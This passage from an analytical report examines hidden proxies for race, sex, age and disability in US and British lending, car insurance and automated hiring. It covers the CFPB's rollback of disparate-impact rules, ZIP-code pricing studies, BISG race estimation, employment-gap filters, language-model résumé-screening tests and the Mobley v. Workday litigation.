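About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposed rule, and most opposed it. Many argued that intentional discrimination is hard to prove, particularly when an automated model makes the decision. With a hidden proxy there is no intent to prove, so even full access to a lender's e-mails and source code would not help a borrower. The National Fair Housing Alliance warns that, without disparate-impact liability, modellers can use data in ways that "bake in" past discrimination.

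The CFPB replies that neutral policies remain unlawful if they are pretexts for discrimination, but a hidden proxy that nobody intended is not a pretext. The agency does not claim that the new comment covers unintended effects. It argues that Congress chose not to make lenders liable for them, and that an agency cannot override that choice for policy reasons.

The CFPB also argues that the threat of liability can lead lenders to treat similar applicants differently because of race. To reduce the risk of a claim, a lender has to compare outcomes by race, and it may then adjust its policies to narrow any gap. The agency argues that a law that pushes lenders toward such unequal treatment may be unconstitutional. It quotes Justice Scalia, who wrote in *Ricci* that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions "place a racial thumb on the scales". It also fears that lenders will avoid new methods that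 could expand credit overall.

Opponents replied that the agency's proposal gave no examples of lenders balancing by race, and that loans differ from university places because approving one applicant does not mean rejecting another. The worry still has some basis, because a cautious lender might drop a useful input when the figures look bad, and then lend less accurately to everyone. But the effects test did not require lenders to drop an input that met a business need. A correction also need not treat individuals differently by race. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed what a health-care algorithm predicted, the new target applied to all patients.

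The CFPB expects the roughly 494,000 institutions subject to Regulation B to spend less on testing, training, regulators' examinations and lawsuits, but it found no data from which to estimate the savings. This makes the argument that the rule will reduce compliance costs difficult to assess. The CFPB estimates only the cost of adapting to the change, at no more than $5,600 to $9,600 per institution. It accepts that some consumers may be more likely "to be denied credit or to pay higher prices".

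The CFPB thinks this harm may be small because lenders must still obey the Fair Housing Act and state laws. A consumer group objected that the same laws would also limit the savings. The agency denied any inconsistency and said lenders would still gain from cheaper examinations. The objection is largely right, because a lender that must keep testing under another law saves little. The largest savings will come where no other law requires testing, which is also where borrowers lose the most protection.

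### Where the lawsuits stand

The National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-plaintiffs filed their suit in Washington, D.C. on 27 May 2026. On 29 October, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts suit with the Legal Defense Fund, announced that suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

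The plaintiffs in Washington did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the amended regulation applies while their case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that Judge Beryl Howell has set a deadline of 12 January 2027 for the last brief. It predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB. A 2006 decision by the appeals court for Washington also gives the agency some support, because the court remarked that the credit Act lacks wording about effects, though it left the question open.

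The plaintiffs also argue that the CFPB skipped required analyses and allowed only 32 days for comments, and that its acting director, Russell Vought, lacked the authority to issue rules. A judge could strike down the rule on one of these grounds without deciding whether the Act covers disparate impact.

Borrowers do not have to wait for either case. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a borrower can argue that the Act covers disparate impact regardless of Regulation B. But the Act protects lenders that comply in good faith with an official regulation, even if a court later finds the regulation invalid. Lenders will probably rely on this clause if anyone sues them over a hidden proxy they used while the amended regulation was in force.

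### The wider federal retreat

The CFPB was acting in line with Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025. The order makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but it can change what agencies enforce and which regulations they keep.

In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules under Title VI. Because *Sandoval* had already ruled out private suits, the repeal left nobody to enforce such rules against the organizations the department funds. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation under the Fair Housing Act. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its employee-selection guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, according to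 Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

These steps differ in force because disparate-impact liability has a different legal basis in each field. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act includes it. An agency can stop enforcing those laws or withdraw its guidance on them, but workers and home buyers can still sue. In credit, the doctrine rested on Regulation B and a few lower-court decisions, so the CFPB could remove much more of it by changing one regulation.

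The Fair Housing Act fills part of the gap. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that it covers mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans. It also protects people with disabilities, a group the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not list. It does not cover ordinary car loans, credit cards or most personal loans, so borrowers harmed by a hidden proxy in those products must rely on state law or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

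The federal government has also begun to question lenders' efforts to reduce racial gaps. The housing department is investigating Wells Fargo over programmes intended to expand home ownership among households of colour. In November 2026, a coalition of states wrote to the bank opposing the investigation. *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, describes the investigation as part of a broader retreat from fair-lending enforcement. Those programmes are openly meant to help particular groups, unlike an adjustment to a credit model, but a lender deciding whether to correct a hidden proxy may still take the investigation into account.

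### State rules that still cover unintended proxies

Every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, according to NCLC, but not all of these laws cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. In May 2026, Maryland added protection against policies with a discriminatory effect to its fair-housing law. The CFPB's reading of the federal Act does not bind state courts when they interpret their own statutes.

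New Jersey has gone further, with detailed rules on disparate impact under its Law Against Discrimination. They apply to lending, employment and housing, and they don't require intent, so they can cover a proxy that a lender has never noticed. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike them down, arguing that they push lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This is close to the CFPB's argument about balancing, but here lenders are using it against a state. If the court accepts the argument, similar rules in other states could be vulnerable.

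Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use artificial intelligence that has the effect of discriminating against employees. The same provision forbids employers "to use zip codes as a proxy" for protected traits. It covers recruitment, hiring and later decisions such as promotion and dismissal.

The part about effects can cover any kind of hidden proxy. The ban on ZIP codes is less clear, because it does not define a proxy. If using ZIP codes "as a proxy" requires a purpose, the ban might not cover an employer whose model happens to give weight to them. If a correlation with race is enough, the ban excludes ZIP codes from hiring models almost everywhere that neighbourhoods are segregated. Even then, a model could recover some of the same information from an applicant's school or commute length, and the employer would have to check the model's effects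 to find out.

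## ZIP codes in insurance and credit

Employers in Illinois may no longer use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected traits, but car insurers in the United States and Britain have long set prices partly by address. How much an address reveals about race depends on how segregated the area is. *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for North Carolina in 2010, when 21.5% of residents were Black. The researchers ranked about 500,000 credit users by the White share of mortgage applicants in their ZIP codes. The tenth of people in the least White ZIP codes lived in areas that were 53% Black on average, compared with 3% for the tenth in the most White ZIP codes. Learning a resident's ZIP code can therefore change the estimated chance that the person is Black from 21.5% to more than half, or to about 3%.

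### Redlining and what followed it

Redlining used this link deliberately. Between 1935 and 1940 the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, drew maps of American cities to help loan officers decide which properties to finance, and coloured "hazardous" areas red. ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* quotes the 1940 entry for East Garfield Park in Chicago, which described the district as "threatened with negro encroachment".

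In the same year, Thurgood Marshall, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that Travelers had refused him car insurance. The company told him the reason was that he lived in a "congested area", meaning Harlem, and not that he was Black. Marshall thought such a case was practically impossible to win in court, since insurers usually had some technical ground for refusing.

In the 1960s, as insurers stopped asking applicants about race, the life insurer MetLife began dividing cities into areas and applied stricter criteria in the minority ones. In 2002 it agreed to pay up to $160 million in compensation.

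Most US car insurers still use rating territories, and say they do so because claims cost more in some places. Most states' laws define unfair discrimination in insurance as price differences that "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". Under that definition, an insurer can generally charge more in a ZIP code with higher losses, however closely ZIP codes track race.

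### One driver in many ZIP codes

In 2017 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine Consumer Reports tested whether losses explain car insurance prices. They asked every state for claims data by ZIP code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied any. According to *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, they calculated the average loss in each ZIP code by dividing liability payouts by the number of insured cars there. They then took each large insurer's quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record, excellent credit and a Toyota Camry.

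For each insurer, the analysis fitted two curves of price against average loss, one for minority ZIP codes and one for the rest. These results come from comparing the two curves at similar losses, mostly in the riskier areas.

| State | Insurers analysed | Insurers charging at least 10% more in minority ZIP codes |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 34 | 33 |
| Missouri | 25 | 21 |
| Texas | 18 | 9 |
| California | 21 | 8 |

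In East Garfield Park, for example, insurers paid out $172 a year per car, compared with $216 in mostly White Lake View. But Geico quoted the teacher $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View.

Much of the Illinois gap is a difference in prices between Chicago and the rest of the state. Across Illinois, State Farm Mutual charged 19% more in minority ZIP codes than in others, but within Chicago it charged about the same in both. State law has required insurers to charge one price for bodily-injury cover throughout the city since 1972, following protests against a "color tax" on Black neighbourhoods. Many insurers charged high prices across all of Chicago, which has a third of the state's minority neighbourhoods, so the statewide figure may partly reflect a surcharge on the city.

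California's gap may have arisen without racial intent. Where a rural ZIP code has too few claims for a reliable estimate, insurers may pool it with neighbouring ones. The pooled estimate was often lower than the state's own figure. Because sparsely populated areas tend to be whiter, this method can act as a hidden proxy for race. The insurers with the widest gaps had disclosed that they used it.

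James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, a trade group, made the industry's main objection in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017). He pointed out that the study compares one driver's premium with the losses of all the drivers in a ZIP code. If residents of minority areas drive less, their average losses will be low, but a newcomer who drives a lot will still be expensive to insure. His numerical example compares ZIP codes with different average losses, which the reporters had avoided doing, but it could easily be redone with ZIP codes that have the same average losses.

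Suppose each mile driven costs insurers 3 cents in a minority ZIP code with dangerous roads and 1.5 cents in a White one with safer roads. Residents drive 5,000 miles a year in the minority ZIP code and 10,000 in the White one, so the average loss is $150 in both. A driver who covers 10,000 miles would cost $300 in the minority ZIP code and $150 in the White one. If an insurer charged this driver those amounts, comparing its premiums with average losses would make it appear to overcharge the minority area by 100%. The same comparison can also understate overcharging if residents of the minority area cost more to insure than this driver for reasons unrelated to its roads.

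In Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017), the reporters reply that they repeated the analysis for more than 40 driver profiles, with consistent results. This does not answer Lynch's objection, because each profile is still a single type of driver compared with all drivers' losses. The reporters also found one insurer, Nationwide, whose own losses by ZIP code were public in California. When they used those figures, the gap for its subsidiary Allied grew from 14% to 21%. This weakens the separate objection that an insurer's losses may differ from the state average, but only for one company.

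Researchers would need claims data for comparable drivers in each ZIP code to determine whether insurers' past losses could explain their prices, but insurers do not publish that data. The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024) also left this question open for the prices it examined.

### What a regulator found in insurers' own data

In Britain, the charity Citizens Advice raised the same concern in 2022. It had noticed that, among its debt clients, people of colour spent about £250 a year more on car insurance than White people. It then requested quotes for invented customers in eight postcodes and found prices at least £280 higher where many people of colour lived. Crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density did not explain the difference. Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance 'ethnicity penalty'* reports that the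 test used 649 quotes and six customer profiles.

Insurers replied that two otherwise identical people in the same postcode pay the same premium whatever their ethnicity, as The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice* reported. This is true, but it would also be true if postcode were a proxy for ethnicity.

In *Discriminatory Pricing*, written for Citizens Advice, Hann, Lynn and colleagues (2023) argued that the higher prices could be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. If so, insurers would have to show that their pricing was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. But the charity had no claims data, so it could not tell whether the higher prices matched higher costs.

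The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, could demand such data. In December 2025, its staff published *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, in which Barakov, Barrett and colleagues studied 6.1 million policies from insurers with 57% of the market. They matched each policy to the ethnic makeup of a neighbourhood of 1,000 to 3,000 residents and compared premiums after adjusting for the insurer's own forecast of claims costs, the customer's age, whether the area was urban, and policy details.

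| Area | Residents from minority ethnic backgrounds | Average premium | Estimate for an all-White area, other things equal | Difference left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £352 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £530 | £13 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £613 | £22 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £599 | £28 |

Without the adjustments, Luton's difference was almost £300. Barakov and colleagues suggest that the £28 remaining after the adjustments could reflect overheads, risks missing from the forecasts, or an extra charge for uncertainty where insurers have little data.

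Adjusting for insurers' cost forecasts hides overcharging if their models overstate costs in minority areas. The FCA staff therefore compared the forecasts with the claims insurers actually paid. The average gap stayed roughly constant as the minority share rose, widening slightly only in the tenth of areas with the highest share. This is evidence against a racial distortion in the forecasts, but it is not conclusive. The claims figure was missing or zero for 53% of policies, and the staff could not always tell whether a claim was missing from the data or had never been made.

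Citizens Advice has since accepted that risk largely explains the differences. Beyond the Vote (2026) reproduces its July 2026 correspondence with a parliamentary committee, in which the charity regretted that no help had followed for people who face higher costs. Its disappointment is understandable, since residents of places like Luton still pay the extra £300. The FCA's work helps assess whether insurers can justify the price, but doesn't settle whether they should spread the cost more widely.

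Poverty may account for some of what remains. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change Policy Ideas to Tackle the Car Insurance Poverty Premium* (2025) describes a University of Bristol test of more than 1,000 quotes in which only the address varied. Drivers in deprived areas paid 15–20% more for reasons the researchers could not directly explain.

### Credit scores and the racial makeup of a ZIP code

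Even a credit score that ignores the address may use facts about borrowers that stand in for race. Sandy and colleagues, writing in the University of Illinois technology-law journal, tried to test this without knowing any borrower's race. They studied the VantageScore credit scores, which range from 300 to 850, of 497,949 people in North Carolina in March 2010. The average score was 648 in the least White tenth of their sample and 708 in the most White tenth.

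The company does not publish its formula, so they approximated it with a regression on 13 credit attributes, such as missed payments, balances and recent applications for credit. The regression explained about 75% of the variation in scores. They then ran two tests.

First, they added the racial makeup of each person's ZIP code to the regression. With the 13 credit attributes held constant, the predicted score fell by 0.22 points for each additional percentage point of Black residents. It was therefore 9.2 points lower in a ZIP code that was 45.2% Black than in one that was 3.5% Black, which could matter to someone just above a lender's cut-off. The racial shares should have added nothing if the 13 attributes captured everything relevant in the score. However, the drop may come from the quarter of the variation that the approximation misses.

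Second, they refitted the original regression using only ZIP codes where at least 97.1% of mortgage applicants were White, so the attributes could hardly gain weight by standing in for race. If the attributes had stood in for race in the full sample, the new weights should have raised the predicted scores in heavily Black ZIP codes. The average prediction in those ZIP codes barely changed, from 658.9 to 658.7. Sandy and colleagues conclude that the attributes were unlikely to be acting as racial proxies in these data, but they do not claim to have proved or disproved a disparate impact.

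The second test is weaker than it looks because the regression predicts the credit score, not repayment. Suppose VantageScore's formula penalised recent credit applications too heavily because they served as a proxy for race in the data used to build it. The same penalty would apply in an all-White ZIP code, so a regression fitted there would show it too. To detect this kind of proxy, researchers would need repayment records to check whether credit applications predict default equally well among White borrowers alone.

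### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The racial makeup of a ZIP code's residents may differ from that of the people who apply for credit there. In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co.* (1980), a plaintiff challenged the company's credit scoring with a chart of acceptance rates and non-White population shares across Atlanta ZIP codes. A federal court held that the chart did not establish even an initial case.

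Auditors therefore often estimate each person's race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method from health research. It combines two facts: the racial makeup of people with a given surname, and the share of each racial group that lives in a given place. The formula is

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". An auditor multiplies the two numbers for each group and divides each product by the sum of the products. The following figures are invented.

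| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Share of each group living in ZIP code 1 | 0.20% | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| Product | 0.00100 | 0.00009 | 0.000025 |
| Estimated probability | 90% | 8% | 2% |

Now suppose someone with the same surname lives in ZIP code 2, home to 0.02% of the Black population, 0.10% of the White population and 0.05% of the rest. The estimated probability that this person is Black is only 17%.

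The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, a surname carries no information about where someone lives. In symbols, P(place | race, surname) = P(place | race). This assumption fails when relatives who share a name live near one another. A later version adds first names and makes a similar assumption about them.

Regulators have relied on estimates of people's race based on their names and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) traces the use of these estimates in lending to a 2013 case in which Ally Bank had to pay $80 million over car-loan pricing. In 2023, Colorado drafted a rule that would require life insurers to use them to test their decisions each year. New York told insurers in 2024 that they could infer protected traits with accepted statistical methods.

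Xin and colleagues tested how an audit changes when it uses estimated race instead of reported race. They used state records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, which include self-reported race. They assigned each voter the average car-insurance quote for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. When they used reported race, quotes were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters.

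They then estimated each voter's race from names and address and assigned the most probable group. Of the 433,825 Black voters, the method labelled 140,072 as White. It also labelled 82,036 White voters as Black. Errors like these dilute a racial gap, because each label now covers a mixture of people. The expected premium for a labelled group is the average of the true groups' premiums, weighted by how many of each the label contains:

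premium of label j = Σₖ (share of label j who truly belong to group k) × (premium of group k).

Measured from the true White average, this gives $2.08 for voters labelled Black and $0.37 for those labelled White. The gap shrinks to $1.71.

When Xin and colleagues compared actual premiums by estimated race, however, they found a gap of $3.42, larger than the true one. The method overstates the gap because it infers race partly from location, which is also used to set premiums. It tends to assign people to the predominant group in their area, so it misses many Black residents of White areas. The people it labels Black disproportionately live in heavily Black ZIP codes, where premiums are higher.

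The distortion remained after adjustment for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, with a gap of $1.74 by reported race and $2.27 by estimated race. An insurer could therefore fail such an audit because of the method's errors, or pass it because of the dilution. Xin and colleagues suggest that trusted third parties could instead link insurers' records to real demographic data without revealing anyone's race to the insurer.

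### Telling a risk factor from a racial proxy

Thefts and collisions are more common in some places, so a ZIP code can predict losses for reasons unrelated to its residents' race. It can also predict losses because it is a proxy for race, which may be correlated with something the insurer has not measured, such as annual mileage. An insurer cannot distinguish these two explanations using only average losses by ZIP code. Suppose 80% of drivers in one ZIP code, North, are Black and 20% are White, and the proportions are reversed in another, South.

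| Expected claims per driver | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| **If only place matters:** Black drivers | $190 | $160 |
| White drivers | $190 | $160 |
| **If only a race-linked factor matters:** Black drivers | $200 | $200 |
| White drivers | $150 | $150 |
| **Average in either case** | $190 | $160 |

An insurer that charges $190 in North and $160 in South covers its costs in both cases. But if only the race-linked factor affects losses, the ZIP code predicts them only because it predicts race, and a White driver in North pays $40 too much while a Black driver in South pays $40 too little.

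To test whether a ZIP code is a proxy for race, insurers' claims can be compared across ZIP codes for drivers of the same race with similar cars and records. If the claims still differ, the ZIP code carries information about risk beyond race. It was acting as a proxy, in Prince and Schwarcz's sense, if the difference disappears, and may be partly a proxy if some of the difference remains. The comparison requires individual claims and reported race, which neither ProPublica nor the FCA had. BISG is a poor substitute for reported race because its estimates depend on the ZIP codes being tested.

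An insurer can also replace the ZIP code with the risks it is supposed to represent, such as local theft rates, traffic and the customer's mileage. If these predict claims as well as the ZIP code did, the insurer no longer needs it. If adding the ZIP code still improves the predictions, some other local risk may be missing, or the ZIP code may be serving as a proxy for race. The insurer would then have to repeat the comparison within racial groups.

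If everyone in North is Black and everyone in South is White, claims data alone cannot separate the effect of place from that of race, because there are no drivers of the same race to compare across the two areas. Even where the data are good, a real difference in risk can result from past discrimination. In East Garfield Park, redlining discouraged investment and the city built an expressway through the area. Where such a history has left a neighbourhood with more thefts or collisions, its ZIP code is an accurate risk factor, but charging by it makes today's residents pay for the effects of that discrimination.

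## Gaps in employment history in résumé screening

A gap in an employment history can reveal several protected traits because of the reasons people stop working. Women take more time out of work than men do, both to give birth and to care for children or sick relatives. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 73% of mothers with children under 18 had a job or were looking for one in 2022, compared with about 93% of fathers. Illness and disability also interrupt careers. About 37% of Americans aged 16 to 64 with a disability had a job in 2023, compared with 75% of those without one.

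Older workers who lose a job tend to take longer to find another. Military families move often, and Defense Department surveys have put unemployment among service members' spouses, most of whom are women, at about 20%. A prison sentence also leaves a gap, and the United States imprisons Black adults at about five times the rate of White adults. These figures measure who is out of work at a given moment, so they are only a rough guide to who has a gap on a résumé.

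### How common the filter is

*Hidden Workers* (2021), a report by Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture, drew attention to software that rejects applicants with gaps. According to American City & County's *Recruiting ‘hidden workers’ can help public administrators fill vacancies, improve productivity*, the researchers surveyed more than 8,000 workers whom employers tend to overlook and more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. In the Harvard Gazette's *Answer to U.S. labor shortage?* (2021), co-author Joseph Fuller says that half of US companies filter out applicants who have been out of work for the last six months or have a longer gap in their history. He is generalising from what executives reported, and a company with such a filter may not use it for every vacancy.

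The report is better known for its estimate of 27 million hidden workers in the United States. The World Economic Forum's *Automated hiring systems are ‘hiding’ candidates from recruiters* (2021) attributes all 27 million to automated screening. This overstates the role of screening, because the estimate includes people who have stopped looking for work and people who have a job but want more hours. Nobody knows how many of the 27 million a gap filter has rejected.

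In the survey, 88% of employers agreed that their hiring process screened out qualified high-skilled people who did not match the exact criteria in the job description. Fuller says companies accept some "collateral damage" in return for efficiency, without realising how much these rejections add to the labour shortage they complain about. But an employer can know that the filter rejects good candidates without knowing that it rejects more women or more disabled people. Companies mostly reward recruiters for hiring fast and cheaply, Fuller says, so recruiters have little reason to check.

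An employer that checks its filter with the four-fifths rule might still miss the disparity, because the rule compares pass rates. If a filter rejects applicants with a gap of more than six months, and 25% of female applicants and 10% of male applicants have one, it rejects women at two and a half times the rate of men. But the ratio of their pass rates is 75 ÷ 90 = 0.83, which is above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

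### How human recruiters react to a gap

The sociologist Katherine Weisshaar tested whether employers care about the reason for a gap. In *From Opt Out to Blocked Out* (2018), she sent fictitious applications from parents to employers in 50 US cities. Some applicants had a job, some had lost one, and others had left work to look after their children. The two groups without a job had been out of work for the same length of time. The table shows how many received a callback.

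| | Mothers | Fathers |
|---|---|---|
| Currently employed | 15.3% | 14.6% |
| Unemployed after losing a job | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| At home with children | 4.9% | 5.4% |

Lost skills could explain why unemployed applicants did worse than employed ones, but not easily why stay-at-home parents did so much worse than the unemployed, since both groups had been out of work equally long. Employers seem to have been reacting to the reason for the gap, perhaps because they took staying home with children as a sign of weak commitment to work.

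Fathers at home fared about as badly as mothers at home, so these employers were not singling out women. But a rule that treats both sexes alike still excludes more women if more women leave work to raise children. Under US law, this would be disparate impact, and a paired test that compared only mothers with fathers would not detect it.

In *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps* (2023), Ariella Kristal and colleagues sent 9,022 applications to British employers. Some résumés gave the dates of each job, while others gave only the number of years the applicant had spent in it. Among applicants with a gap, résumés without dates received about 15% more callbacks. They also received about 8% more than dated résumés with no gap, so hiding the gap cannot fully explain the benefit. Follow-up experiments suggest that stating the number of years makes an applicant's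 experience more noticeable.

An employer could adopt this format by having its application form ask for the number of years in each job instead of dates. A filter for six-month gaps could not then detect them, and the employer would have one less clue to the applicant's age.

### Whether a gap predicts performance

An employer defending a gap filter under Title VII would have to show that it is job-related. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *BiasLab* that they know of no published study that directly establishes whether people with gaps perform as well as others once hired. Most research concerns callbacks and pay. They cite one study in which mothers returning from career breaks earned up to 31% less, but lower pay could come from lower productivity or from employers' prejudice against gaps.

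Fuller says companies with established programmes for hiring hidden workers find them more productive and more likely to stay. But this evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, and companies that chose to run such programmes probably selected and supported their recruits with care. The recruits also include veterans and people with criminal records, so the result is weak evidence about employment gaps themselves.

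A correlation between employment gaps and performance would not show that the gap itself matters. Suppose an employer's records show that people with gaps leave sooner. If they do so because some of them have a recurring illness, the gap is useful to the employer because it points to disability, which makes it a proxy in Prince and Schwarcz's sense. If they leave sooner because some of them have outdated skills, a skills test would measure this directly and would not reject those who had kept their skills current.

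### Language models' answers and their choices

Many employers now use language models to read résumés. Guey and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether they agreed that people with employment gaps do their jobs as well as people with unbroken work histories. They separately asked whether the models agreed with the opposite claim. They asked each question 30 times in each of 12 languages, for 720 answers per model.

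The researchers scored answers from +2 for strong agreement to −2 for strong disagreement, reversed the sign for the opposite claim, and averaged the results. A positive score means that the answers favoured people with gaps on average. All ten models scored above zero, from 0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1.78 for GPT-5.2.

Some differences between models don't show in the average. Qwen3-235B tended to reject both claims. It scored −0.21 on the first, that people with gaps perform as well, and 1.27 on the opposite claim because it disagreed with that more firmly. Its average of 0.53 therefore looks like mild support for people with gaps. DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 Flash showed the same pattern more weakly.

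An employer can't tell even from GPT-5.2's high score which résumés the model would choose. A direct question about gaps makes the subject obvious, and training may have taught the model which answer people find acceptable. In a résumé, the gap is one detail among many and no one asks about it. A model could also state that people with gaps perform equally well on average and still rank the applicant with more recent experience higher. Human employers can be inconsistent in the same way, which is why researchers send them applications as well as questionnaires.

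In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested models' actual choices. They generated pairs of résumés from 186 real job descriptions and asked nine language models to pick the better candidate or abstain. When one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and more, Claude Sonnet 4 picked that candidate 96% of the time. When only demographic cues such as names differed, the models should have abstained, but they often chose someone, and for some jobs certain models favoured women or Black candidates. The researchers did not vary employment gaps, so their results cannot confirm or refute the answers in *BiasLab*.

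Their method could be adapted to gaps, but a gap is harder to isolate than a name. If two applicants started work in the same year and only one has a two-year gap, that applicant has two years' less experience. If the researchers give both the same experience, the one with the gap must have started two years earlier and will look older. A good test would include both comparisons and vary the explanation for the gap, to separate the effects of parental leave, illness and redundancy.

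Earlier tests of cues for pregnancy and disability give some reason for concern. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) describe a 2023 test of the chatbots Claude, Bard and GPT that found limited bias related to pregnancy. They also asked GPT-4 to rank a student's CV against a copy that added a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and a membership, all related to disability. GPT-4 showed a bias against the copy, even though it was objectively stronger. Giving the model instructions about disability and inclusion reduced the bias. The experiment used only one CV and one vacancy, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to the models that employers use in late 2026.

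### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, brought the best-known US lawsuit over automated screening. He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use software from Workday, and he says all of them rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., according to the 2024 ruling in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Mobley could not see how the software worked. He sued Workday itself, and other applicants later joined him.

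Their complaints and résumés contain several inputs that could stand in for a protected trait.

| Input | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| A degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college | Race |
| Graduation in 1995 | Age |
| Personality tests and other assessments | Depression, anxiety or cognitive impairment |
| Interruptions in employment, medical leave, and patterns of treatment and recovery | Cancer, asthma and other physical illness |

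In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. She allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed, so Workday could still be liable for a proxy that nobody intended.

In May 2025 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed job applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action against Workday over age discrimination. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes a Workday tool called Candidate Skills Match, which compares an applicant's skills with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The judge reasoned that all these applicants share the question of whether Workday's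 system disadvantages older people, even if employers rely on it to different degrees. The plaintiffs needed only substantial allegations at that stage, so the order did not decide whether the system discriminates.

Employment gaps became an issue in the Workday case through the disability claim of Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma. HR Dive (2026) reports that the judge dismissed her claim in March 2026 because it contained "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities. Hughes had to explain how software she had never examined might have detected her illness. Her lawyers then alleged that the tools used employment interruptions, medical leave and signs of treatment, which often accompany conditions like hers.

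The judge let the revised claim proceed on 22 June. Workday had objected that the proxy theory was new, but the judge found that it fell within the changes she had already permitted (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She did not rule on whether the tools use gaps or medical leave as proxies.

The plaintiffs' claim will be difficult to prove. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs may have to measure the tools' effects without seeing the company's own test results.

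Workday denies the allegations and told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" traits such as race, age or disability. This is a version of fairness through unawareness, and it doesn't answer the claim about Hughes, because a tool can penalise medical leave without identifying anyone as disabled. Workday's more substantial defences, in filings on 10 November 2026, are that it makes no hiring decisions, that customers choose and configure the features themselves, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age collective.

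In those filings, Workday opposes the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, and asks the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. The hearing on the collective is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). If Workday wins, each applicant will have to pursue the age claim alone, and few people could afford the statistical evidence it requires.

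According to Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, a 2025 suit against the broadcaster Sirius XM alleges that software from another company, iCIMS, excluded Black applicants by using their schools, employment history and ZIP codes.

### Racial gaps without a résumé

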